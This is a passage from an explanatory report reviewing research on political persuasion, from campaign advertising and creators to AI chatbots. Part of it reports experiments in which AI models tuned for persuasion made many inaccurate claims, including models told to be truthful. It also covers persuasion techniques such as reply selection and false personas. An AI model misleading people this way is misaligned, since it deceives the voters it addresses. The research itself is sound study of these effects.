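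The effect of repetition also depends on the audience. Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* summarises a 2023 experiment that repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. With repetition, people who were well disposed towards scientific authority found the messages easier to read and became more likely to support action. Those who distrusted scientific authority found them more tiring and became less likely to support it. Repetition seems to have magnified the effect of source credibility, so a distrusted sender could lose support by posting more.

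A language model could keep readers from tiring as quickly by rewording each post. Advertising research gives this some support. In 1990, David Schumann, Petty and Scott Clemons found that cosmetic changes between repeated adverts helped with people who had little interest in the product, while interested people responded better to changes in the arguments. AI can supply both kinds of variation cheaply, though new arguments run out sooner than new wordings.

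### One more message to many voters

Political campaigns mostly hope to reach many people a few times each. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 American field and natural experiments on leaflets, phone calls, doorstep visits and adverts. The table shows the average effect on support for a candidate or a side, in percentage points. The 95% interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

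| Election and timing | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Party primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The best estimate is that campaign contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic figure consistent with the evidence is about one in 175. The effect is clearer for ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a policy. The estimate for primaries is larger but much less certain.

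Kalla and Broockman then added nine studies of their own with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. The average effect in general elections was again about zero. Poor canvassing probably doesn't explain this, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor. In Ohio in August 2016, its visits raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points, but the effect was gone by election day. When canvassers used the same programme closer to the vote, it had no detectable effect even soon after the visits.

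Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels and competing information. In a general election, most voters can already judge from the party label which candidate suits them, and by autumn the news has supplied any other information they care to remember. Voters in primaries and ballot measures have no such label, so a message can influence them more. This fits the experiments on party cues, in which information about an unfamiliar policy weakened the party's influence.

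Kalla and Broockman give two reasons to doubt that these voters had already heard too much for another message to work: most voters in their studies had received no other persuasive visit at home, and messages did work in hotly contested primaries. Opposing campaigns could not have cancelled out the effect either, because they did not know which voters the researchers had randomly chosen for contact. But each experiment compares one extra contact with none, so, as Kalla and Broockman acknowledge, a whole campaign might still have a cumulative effect that the experiments don't detect.

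Adverts do only slightly better even when people are certain to watch them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week they showed some participants new campaign adverts and others an advert for car insurance. The political adverts moved opinion of the targeted candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Effects were similarly small for Democrats and Republicans, for attacks and praise, and for adverts from candidates and outside groups.

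That last result suggests that paying a stranger to deliver a political advert has about as little effect as delivering it oneself. It is not good evidence that the source is unimportant, because Coppock and colleagues compared different adverts, not the same advert under different names, and an unfamiliar campaign group is not a trusted messenger.

Effects this small can still decide a close election if enough people see the adverts. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) cite research in which television advertising's small effects per person added up to meaningful ones when there was a lot of advertising. But heavy advertising does not guarantee a visible result. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment with digital adverts that appeared on screens more than 1.1 million times, and estimated a very small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

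### Do effects fade or build up?

Messages sent over several months could add up to a large shift in opinion, or later ones could do little more than replace the effects that had worn off. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tried to test both possibilities in *Dynamic Persuasion*, using material in the style of Fox News, a conservative American channel, and MSNBC, a liberal one.

In one of their experiments, people who watched an MSNBC clip wanted to break up, on average, 0.49 more of the nine big technology companies listed than people who watched a clip about cooking. A week later the gap was 0.23, a little under half as large. In an earlier experiment, a Fox article against legalising marijuana still had a detectable effect about two weeks after people read it. Other effects, including that of a Fox article on technology companies, disappeared within the week. A short item from a partisan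 channel can therefore influence opinion for a week or more, but the effect often fades sooner.

AI conversations have a much larger initial effect, but most of it also fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), AI moved opinion by 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation. When the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later, 1.9 points remained. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero.

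A simple model shows how the rate of decay limits accumulation. Suppose someone receives one message a week, each message adds the same effect e, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. After many weeks, the effect just after the latest message approaches:

e × (1 + r + r² + …) = e / (1 − r)

If 47% of a message's effect survives each week, as with the MSNBC clip, weekly messages can produce at most 1.9 times the effect of a single message. If 95% survives, the limit is 20 times. Sending messages more often raises the limit, but the calculation is based on the generous assumption that the tenth message works as well as the first. The limits are too low, however, if part of each effect never fades, because repeated messages could then keep adding to that part.

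Experiments have not settled how much a second message adds. Baum and colleagues gave some people partisan articles in two successive weeks and found no reliable evidence that two articles had more effect than one. But at most 148 people read each combination of articles, and the results were extremely imprecise. Two Fox articles could have had anything from 5.9 times the effect of one to a large effect in the opposite direction.

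Baum and colleagues then calculated how many people a proper test would need. If the second message worked as well as the first, even their simplest design would need 11,028 people. Halving the effect to be detected roughly quadruples the sample, so a second message half as effective as the first would require about 44,000. They think diminishing returns are more likely, and they doubt that most researchers could afford such an experiment. Of the few earlier studies they review, one found a smaller gain from the second exposure and another found none. The lack of proof that effects accumulate is therefore weak evidence that they don't.

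A newspaper boycott lets us study the effects of exposure over decades. In 1989, 97 Liverpool football fans were fatally injured in a crush at the Hillsborough stadium, and *The Sun*, a British tabloid, published false stories blaming them. Many people in Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, stopped buying the paper for good. Over the following years, *The Sun* campaigned against the European Union. Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof (2021) compared how attitudes to Europe changed in Merseyside and elsewhere in England. Attitudes in Merseyside became more favourable, especially among working-class people who had given up the paper and people who grew up during the boycott.

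This is some of the best evidence that exposure whose effect is too small to detect in an experiment can matter over a generation. The comparison assumes that opinion in Merseyside would otherwise have followed the same path as elsewhere, which is hard to prove for a place with such distinctive politics. It also can't separate the effect of repetition from that of trust. *The Sun*'s readers chose it and paid for it every day, so they lost a familiar source as well as thousands of articles. An anonymous account that posts as often would not have that relationship with its readers.

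### The same case from several people

Arguments can be more persuasive when they come from several people instead of one. Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty showed this in 1981 with videos of students arguing for compulsory final exams. Some viewers saw one speaker give three arguments, while others saw three speakers give one of those arguments each. The three speakers were more persuasive.

Harkins and Petty's explanation is that a new speaker renews people's attention. Viewers who heard several speakers thought harder about the arguments. When the arguments were weak, this extra thought made several speakers less persuasive than one. An operator who spreads a weak argument through seven accounts may therefore only make its weakness more noticeable.

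The advantage of having several speakers also depends on whether the audience thinks they reached their views separately. When Harkins and Petty (1987) told some participants that the speakers had worked together as a committee, the advantage disappeared. People seem to listen more closely to several speakers because they expect each to know different things. This agrees with the Bayesian account of independent sources.

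But unless someone points it out, people often overlook that messages depend on one another, as when several reports draw on a single source. In 2007, Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues found that when one member of a group repeated an opinion, people judged it to be more common in the group, almost as if several members had expressed it. They knew only one person was speaking, but familiarity still made the opinion seem widespread.

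AI is better suited to imitating several speakers than to repeating one message. It can give each account a different argument, as Harkins and Petty's three speakers had, as well as different wording. But those speakers appeared on video, and they discussed student exams, a less partisan subject than immigration or abortion. The results show that an argument can have more effect when its sources seem independent, but they don't show how much a network of false personas adds in an election.

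### Why reach usually matters more than persuasiveness

In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) argues that research focuses too much on how much a message persuades each person who sees it and too little on how many people see it. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as average ones. So an average message with a huge audience will usually have more impact than an excellent message with an ordinary audience.

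In the 2016 advertising experiments, the effects on candidates' favourability averaged 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.07. An advert two standard deviations above the average would move opinion by about 0.19 points, roughly four times the average effect. But an average advert seen by a million people would still have about 25 times the total effect of that stronger advert seen by 10,000.

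Reaching more people doesn't always change more minds. A larger audience multiplies whatever effect a message has, so if that effect is zero, as it often seems to be late in a general election, the total is zero too. Some messages push people the other way, and showing those to more people does more damage to the sender's cause. The qualities that attract viewers also may not be the ones that persuade them. According to Campaigns & Elections' *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?*, strategists at the research group Harmony Labs tested a series of videos on Facebook and found that the most viral ones were not necessarily the most persuasive, and that in some cases more views went with less persuasion.

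Differences in reach are also easier to observe than to create. A campaign can rewrite a weak argument, but it can't choose to have a hundred times the audience. Guinaudeau (2025) analysed a large random sample of American TikTok videos from October 2024 and October 2025. Political videos made up 1% of the content and 3% of what people watched, but a small group of producers received an extreme share of the attention. Reach therefore depends partly on who is speaking, before anyone decides whether to believe them.

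### When text is free but attention is not

Even before AI, writing was a small part of the cost of reaching a large audience. If a consultant charges $300 to write a leaflet for 300,000 homes, the text costs a tenth of a cent per home, while printing and postage might cost 50 cents, so having AI write it for free would save the campaign very little. Free text makes a larger difference when each recipient needs different words, as in a personal reply or a conversation, or when the sender could not have afforded a writer.

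Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI to help such low-capacity groups more than it changes public opinion as a whole. They think most people will still consume little political news, however much AI produces. AI may therefore do more to make campaigns affordable for these groups than to make campaigns more effective.

On social media, delivery is also nearly free, and posts compete for attention. Suppose an operator writes 1,000 of the million posts on a subject, and every post gets equal attention. The operator then gets 0.1% of the total. Posting ten times as much would raise that share to about 1%, but if everybody else also posts ten times as much, it returns to 0.1%. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), from Columbia SIPA's Institute of Global Politics, describes similar conditions, with AI-made content now common on most social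 media sites and much of it designed to grab attention.

The best argument for sending more messages is that reach is uneven. If one post in 10,000 goes viral, an operator who publishes 100 posts has about a 1% chance of a viral hit, while one who publishes 10,000 has about a 63% chance. Cheap text also lets campaigns test more versions, which helps because, as Hewitt and colleagues found, it is hard to predict which adverts will persuade. They add that the benefits of testing go mainly to campaigns with enough money to show the winning adverts widely.

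The 63% figure assumes that every post has the same independent chance of success. Thousands of posts from accounts with no followers probably have a much lower chance of producing a success, since platforms may filter them out as a group and viewers mostly watch producers who already have an audience. The same number of posts would have better odds if people with a following shared them.

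## What does a messenger people already trust add?

People with a following can add trust as well as reach to a message. In 1940, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through a presidential campaign and found that the voters mentioned political conversations more often than radio or newspapers. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed this finding into the theory of the two-step flow in *Personal Influence* (1955). In their account, ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, who follow a subject more closely than most people, and then to the leaders' friends, relatives and colleagues.

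In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described a one-sided version of such ties. A television viewer can feel that a performer is a friend, although the performer has never heard of the viewer. Psychologists call this a parasocial relationship. Social media creators encourage these feelings by talking about their lives and replying to comments.

It is hard to tell from ordinary life whether such trust changes opinions. People choose friends and creators who resemble them, so a follower who agrees with a creator may have agreed all along. Followers may also pay more attention to a creator than to an advert, or the creator may make different arguments. A good test has to rule out all three explanations.

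### Following new creators through an election

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, dealt with the first problem by deciding at random which kind of creator people would follow. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged most of them to follow five creators who were new to them. An algorithm picked the five to suit each person's interests, from one of three pools of twenty:

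| | Mostly apolitical | Political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual content | Food, fashion, humour and so on, with occasional policy videos | News and progressive, often partisan, commentary | Comedy, travel, animals, music |
| Share of videos about politics | 20% | 77% | 10% |
| Typical video length | 53 seconds | 88 seconds | 59 seconds |
| Followers' trust in January (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

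The mostly apolitical creators were fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, which paid each of them to make about ten fact-checked videos over a year on climate, democracy, the economy or health. The videos favoured liberal positions without endorsing a party. Six of the twenty political creators were also fellows. Two of the paper's five authors came from the initiative and helped design the experiment and interpret the results, but they had no access to the data.

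Two other groups followed nobody new. One received a text message and email every two weeks summarising the initiative's messages in five bullet points. The other was the control group and received nothing.

Chmel and colleagues also varied how strongly they encouraged people to watch. Some participants received only the recommendations, and others also earned a dollar for each creator they followed. A third set could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos. The questions avoided politics so that the quizzes themselves wouldn't teach any. The two weaker encouragements raised viewing only about 30% as much as the quizzes did, so the main results come from the quiz takers. Each of the three creator groups started with about 360 of them, and they watched roughly 60 videos from their five creators over the whole period.

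The table compares the quiz takers with the control group and with people who followed non-political creators. Effects are in standard deviations, except for the vote, which is in percentage points. An asterisk marks results that were significant at the 5% level. Where the researchers had predicted the direction of an effect, they used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass.

| Outcome | Mostly apolitical, against control | Mostly apolitical, against non-political | Political, against control | Political, against non-political |
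|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal policy views, just before the election | 0.05 | 0.15* | 0.03 | 0.12* |
| Liberal policy views, January | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Donations to liberal over conservative causes, January | 0.21* | 0.19* | 0.15* | 0.13* |
| Favourable view of Democrats, just before the election | 0.01 | 0.09* | 0.05 | 0.13* |
| Favourable view of Republicans, just before the election | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.07* | −0.07* |
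| Reported vote for Kamala Harris | −1.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 6.5* |

Much of the apparent effect on policy views depends on the comparison group. Just before the election, people who followed progressive creators held views close to the control group's. They differed more from followers of non-political creators because that group had moved almost 0.1 standard deviations to the right. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the quizzes led these mostly liberal young adults to spend more time on social media, where the political content was more conservative than they were. If so, the progressive creators offset a rightward shift. But that shift was only borderline significant, so part of the difference between followers of progressive and non-political creators could be due to chance.

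Comparing people who followed progressive creators with people who followed non-political ones isolates the effect of the progressive creators' content, because both groups had new people to watch and quizzes to take. Comparing the progressive creators' followers with the control group measures the effect of the whole treatment, including the extra time online, and by that measure the change in policy views was small.

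The donations are better evidence of a change. In January, participants divided $100 among ten charities and campaign groups, and the researchers paid out a random 50 of these choices. In the control group, 61% gave to at least one liberal cause. The share was 12.7 percentage points higher among followers of mostly apolitical creators and 8.5 points higher among followers of political ones. After the researchers corrected for making 94 comparisons, the donations and a gain in political knowledge were the most robust results. With the same correction, the effects on policy and partisan views that had looked significant had an estimated false-positive chance of up to 30%.

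Political creators had more influence on how people saw the parties. Their followers were 6.5 points more likely to report voting for Harris than followers of non-political creators, and 4.5 points more likely than followers of mostly apolitical ones. But they did not report voting for more Democrats in other races, and for the Senate they were 8.4 points less likely to report a Democratic vote than followers of non-political creators. A real shift towards the party should not produce this pattern, and Chmel and colleagues are cautious about the Harris result. Neither kind of creator raised turnout.

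Participants might also say what they think the researchers want to hear, and 73% guessed that the experiment's purpose related to political attitudes. But those who followed mostly apolitical creators gave more to liberal causes even though they did not notice their feeds becoming more liberal. Chmel and colleagues also used voting records to identify people who had falsely claimed to vote and might therefore want to give respectable answers. The creators' estimated effects were nearly the same among these people as among everyone else.

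### Did trust or the number of political videos matter more?

Progressive creators who were mostly apolitical had about as much effect on policy views as political ones, although they posted far less about politics. A participant who watched a typical mix of about 60 videos would have seen about 12 political videos from mostly apolitical creators, or 46 from political ones. On this estimate, the mostly apolitical creators shifted policy views nearly five times as much per political video.

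Chmel and colleagues attribute this advantage to trust. In January, followers rated mostly apolitical creators 0.29 points more trustworthy than political ones on a five-point scale, a statistically significant difference. The Bayesian account of testimony suggests why. A partisan commentator would praise a progressive policy whether or not it worked, so the praise is weak evidence. A cook who almost never mentions politics has less obvious reason to praise it regardless, and may have earned credibility with recipes that turned out well.

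But the experiment varied the type of creator, not trust on its own. Diminishing returns could produce much of the same advantage even if both kinds of creator were equally trusted. If followers' opinions stopped moving after the first dozen political videos, the total effects would be equal. Dividing them by 12 videos for the mostly apolitical creators and 46 for the others would make the mostly apolitical creators look nearly four times as persuasive per video. If each doubling of the number of videos instead added the same amount, they would still look about two and a half times as persuasive.

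The content differed too. The fellowship's videos covered climate, democracy, the economy and health, the same four subjects as the survey's main policy questions. Political creators spent much of their time on politicians and news, and 58% of their videos mentioned politicians or parties. Their videos would probably move views of Harris more and views of health insurance less, even if followers trusted both kinds of creator equally. The results roughly fit this pattern.

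Parasocial ties, the sense of friendship that followers feel with a creator, are an even less certain explanation. Participants felt "very" or "extremely" connected to about a quarter of their assigned creators, which is a lot for a few months of short videos. But if these ties made the mostly apolitical creators more persuasive, their followers should have felt more connected to them than followers of political creators did. The difference was slight and well within the margin of error.

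The best evidence that trust matters comes from differences between participants. The creators had larger effects on people who found them more trustworthy and felt closer to them, even though these people had not watched more of the videos. But participants gave their ratings after months of viewing, and people may come to trust a creator more because that creator persuaded them. Chmel and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by predicting each person's ratings from answers given before the experiment. They found a similar pattern, but the estimates were less precise.

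To separate the effect of trust from the effect of content, researchers would need creators to read the same script to their existing followers and to strangers. Chmel and colleagues explain that this is difficult because creators' income depends on their content, so few would change it for an experiment at a price researchers could afford, and because platforms make it hard to find and survey creators' followers.

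Chmel and colleagues expect long-standing followers to respond more strongly than people who were paid to watch, because those followers chose the creator and have had longer to form a bond. But followers often share the creator's views already, which leaves less room for persuasion, and in the experiment the effects seemed to be smaller among Democrats. Followers may also object when a familiar creator turns political. They cite research by Eunji Kim and Erin York, which found that loyal followers engaged less with Instagram influencers who suddenly started posting about politics after the Israel-Hamas war began.

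### The same messages without a creator

The group that received texts and emails provides the closest test of what a creator adds to a message. Those messages used bullet points to summarise the issues the fellows chose their subjects from, but they didn't come from a familiar person. If the messenger matters a great deal, the mostly apolitical creators should have done much better than the texts and emails.

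The mostly apolitical creators raised the share of people giving to a liberal cause by 12.7 points, compared with 4.6 for the messages. But on an overall index of political views, which included donations once people had made them, the creators' advantage over the messages was 0.01 standard deviations before the election and 0.07 in January, and both differences could be due to chance. The researchers had not planned this index in advance, but it combines many answers and so measures small differences more precisely than any single question.

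The creators also got far more of their audience's time. Sixty videos of typical length take about 53 minutes to watch, while five bullet points every two weeks take a few minutes in all. A creator's advantage over the messages might come from trust, the extra time or livelier presentation. That advantage was small on most measures, so trust could have added only a little on those measures in this comparison.

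A creator can also offer a campaign people's attention. After the quizzes ended, participants kept watching several videos a week from their assigned creators, according to YouTube histories that some of them shared. In an earlier experiment, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead, but most soon returned to their old habits when the payments stopped. A creator whom people enjoy watching can keep reaching them without paying for each contact, even if each message persuades no better than an email.

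### A short trial with unfamiliar influencers

Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2026), in *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*, found no sign that political influencers changed students' political attitudes. According to UTHealth Houston's *New Study Finds Viewing Political TikTok Influencers Can Increase Negative Emotional Affect*, the researchers randomly assigned 232 students to watch daily videos from pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or non-political accounts for five days. Students who watched the political videos reported feeling more distressed, upset and afraid.

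The trial was too small to detect effects like those of the longer experiment, so this apparent failure of messengers with a following is inconclusive. With about 77 students in each of three groups, a simple comparison between two groups would reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Asking the same questions beforehand would make the comparison more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect a shift of 0.1.

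Five days also gave the students little time to come to trust anyone, so the result is better evidence about brief contact with unfamiliar influencers than about trusted messengers. Michelangelo Landgrave, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview for Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine's *TikTok doesn’t change minds—it changes moods* (2026) that emotional effects may build up faster than changes in political views. Landgrave also said that the videos were so short that the influencers relied on emotion more than argument. That may partly explain the weak result, since the students heard few reasons to change their minds, whoever was speaking.

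### A text from a friend

Friendships go both ways, unlike followers' relationships with creators. *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (Schein, Vafa and colleagues, 2021) analysed an experiment run by Outvote, an app for reminding friends to vote, before the American midterm elections of November 2018. About 5,000 users sent some 132,000 messages over three months.

Outvote let users queue the friends they wanted to text, and in any queue of five or more the app skipped each person with a probability of 5%. The skipped friends served as a control group, and because they were skipped at random, users' choice of whom to text did not bias the comparison. The simplest experiment would have told users which of their contacts to text, but a random selection might have included a boss or a former partner, and a message to either could have felt like spam.

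But many people did not end up in the intended condition. Users often stopped before reaching the end of a queue, so only 29% of the people the app did not skip received a message. Of the people it skipped, 13% received one anyway, usually because a user added them to a later queue. Schein and colleagues corrected for this much as Velez and colleagues did for their covert chatbot. They divided the difference in turnout between the groups by the difference in the share who received a message, which was 16 percentage points. If a message raised turnout by 8 points, turnout in the two groups would differ by only about 1.3 points, which is hard to detect. Schein and colleagues therefore concentrated on people higher in the queues, who were more likely to receive a message as intended, and on people they could match reliably to voting records.

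Schein and colleagues estimated that a friend's message raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 15.3. The estimate applies only to people who would receive a message if the app did not skip them and would not receive one if it did. It leaves out people whom a user would have texted anyway, who may have been the closest friends. The researchers rank the effect among the largest reported for efforts to raise turnout. Impersonal methods that campaigns can easily expand, such as mass texts and emails, typically add less than one point.

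The wording can hardly explain such a large effect. The researchers estimate that 98% of the messages were the app's default text or a minor variation, such as an added emoji. The most common one reminded the recipient of the election date and gave a link for finding a polling place. Users could already send ready-made text with almost no effort, so a language model would have saved them little. Unlike these messages, a mass texting campaign lacked the friendship between sender and recipient.

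Even so, the experiment did not compare a friend with a stranger sending the same words. The figure for impersonal messages comes from other studies, and the bottom of the interval, 1.2 points, is only slightly above it. The effect could also come from attention rather than trust, since people may open a friend's text and ignore a campaign's. That distinction might not matter to a campaign, but it would matter to an impersonator, because if the friend's name only gets a message opened, the argument inside still has to persuade.

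Raising turnout is also different from changing opinions. Someone who already intends to vote may need only a reminder, or the thought that a friend might ask about it afterwards. About 88% of the messages came from non-partisan campaigns and did not ask the recipient to support anyone. The creators in the 2024 experiment, by contrast, shifted some political preferences without raising turnout. A friend who can get someone to vote may therefore be much less able to change whom that person votes for.

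## How far do AI-written arguments shift opinion without a trusted messenger?

Friends and popular creators bring both attention and trust to a message. In most experiments with language models, researchers secure attention by paying people to read a text or hold a conversation, but the messages don't come from anyone the participants know. The results show how far arguments can move opinion once people are reading them.

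### Early studies of single messages

In 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, write articles modelled on real covert propaganda. About 24% of Americans who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claims, compared with 47% of those who read an original article and 44% of those who read one by GPT-3. Hui Bai and colleagues (2025) compared AI-written and human-written messages supporting policies such as a carbon tax and a public smoking ban. Walsh (2025) reports that the two kinds were about equally persuasive, though the effects were small and readers did not know who had written what. Readers thought the human messages were persuasive because of their stories and personal experience, and the AI messages because of their logic and clearly presented facts.

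*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven comparisons of AI and human persuaders, with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. AI therefore persuaded people about as well as humans did, not that it failed to persuade them. Results varied a good deal between studies, but with only 12 estimates the researchers could not trace the variation to any single cause, such as the model, the subject or whether people could reply.

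Their search ended in May 2025, and three of the seven studies used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the average mostly describes AI that is now several generations old. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports a similar overall result from an earlier meta-analysis of 121 experiments. Reviews in this field go out of date quickly. Velez and colleagues cite a continually updated review, the AI Trials Observatory, which covers trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs.

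### Does conversation add anything?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three much larger experiments. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political positions. The models ranged from those small enough to run on a laptop to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with one of the models. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

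Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation with an AI model. A message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. For both models, the message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

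These static messages shifted opinion far more than the campaign adverts of 2016, although neither carried a trusted name. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because new information has more effect when people know little. Americans had been hearing about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton for months, whereas few people in Britain have a settled view on most of the 707 policy positions.

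A conversation's extra three points could come from answering people's particular objections or from giving them more to read, since nine minutes of dialogue usually contains far more than 200 words. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from interaction in two American studies. A generic message persuaded people about as well as a message tailored to them or an exchange designed to make them think harder. A three-point difference is easy to miss in a smaller experiment, so the British results are better evidence that conversations persuade more, but they don't show why.

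### What makes a model more persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much more persuasive AI-written arguments become with a bigger model, extra training, different instructions or personal data about the reader.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
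| Picking the most promising of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personalising the conversation | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. OpenAI's changes between them increased persuasive power by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times the computing power.

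The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download and change such a model, so safeguards on the big commercial systems would not stop a determined operator. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations did not make them detectably more persuasive.

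Personalisation added no more than one point, whether the model received a person's opinion and reasons for it or the researchers trained it on details such as age, ideology and party. An earlier paper, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than its generic ones. This may be because most people respond to much the same arguments. These results have little bearing on personal trust, because knowing someone's age and politics does not give a persuader the standing of a friend.

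The researchers tried eight sets of instructions. The most effective told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence, and it moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging, also did worse. Human canvassers have used that method successfully door to door, so its weaker result here may only mean that a 2025 chatbot could not imitate it well.

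The instructions that made the models most persuasive also produced the most fact-checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of these claims in a conversation its information density. Comparing the eight sets of instructions, they found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions in the three experiments, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among commercial models.

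### More persuasive conversations were less accurate

The researchers checked 466,769 claims, mostly with an AI system whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% of the claims accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When models were told to use facts and evidence, the share of their claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and, in one experiment, from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5.

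Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an operator who combined the most effective model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who started out opposed. These conversations would contain 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in an average condition. Inaccurate claims would therefore rise from about one to about seven per conversation, and accurate claims from about five to about sixteen, so a person could learn more from the conversation while also being misled more.

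False claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The stronger evidence is that conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

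The trade-off varies between AI models. In the group's 2026 experiments against human experts, some of the newer models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same effect on people in these experiments, so a manipulator could benefit from either kind of model.

### Voters and candidates in three countries

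Opinions of well-known candidates should be harder to change than opinions of unfamiliar policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

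Smithsonian magazine reports that Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump one moved more than two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points. David Rand, a senior author on the study, told AFP that about one in ten people there changed how they said they would vote (The Star, 2025).

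The American effect is small, but the average advert in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments moved opinion of a candidate even less, by the equivalent of about 1.25 points on the same scale. Rand told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than a campaign advert's. The largest shift came in a separate test with about 500 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Campaign contact also has more effect in ballot measures than in general elections.

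Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). This matters for the comparison with trusted messengers because, in the Bayesian account of testimony, if a source will argue for whichever side it is assigned, its endorsement of Harris adds no weight and only its evidence should matter.

The experiment partly supports this. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, reports that the effect fell by more than half when Lin and colleagues stopped the models from using facts and evidence. But participants could rarely have checked those facts during a short chat, so they must have trusted an openly partisan model somewhat to be honest. That trust was not always deserved. The journal's *Peer Review File* describes the pro-Trump models as less accurate than the pro-Harris ones, even though the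 researchers had told both to be truthful.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Earlier studies had found AI only as persuasive as humans, but by 2026 it was much more persuasive. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Kobi Hackenburg's team arranged 18,978 online conversations between 6,923 British participants and an AI, a human persuader or a control chatbot that discussed non-political topics.

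| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
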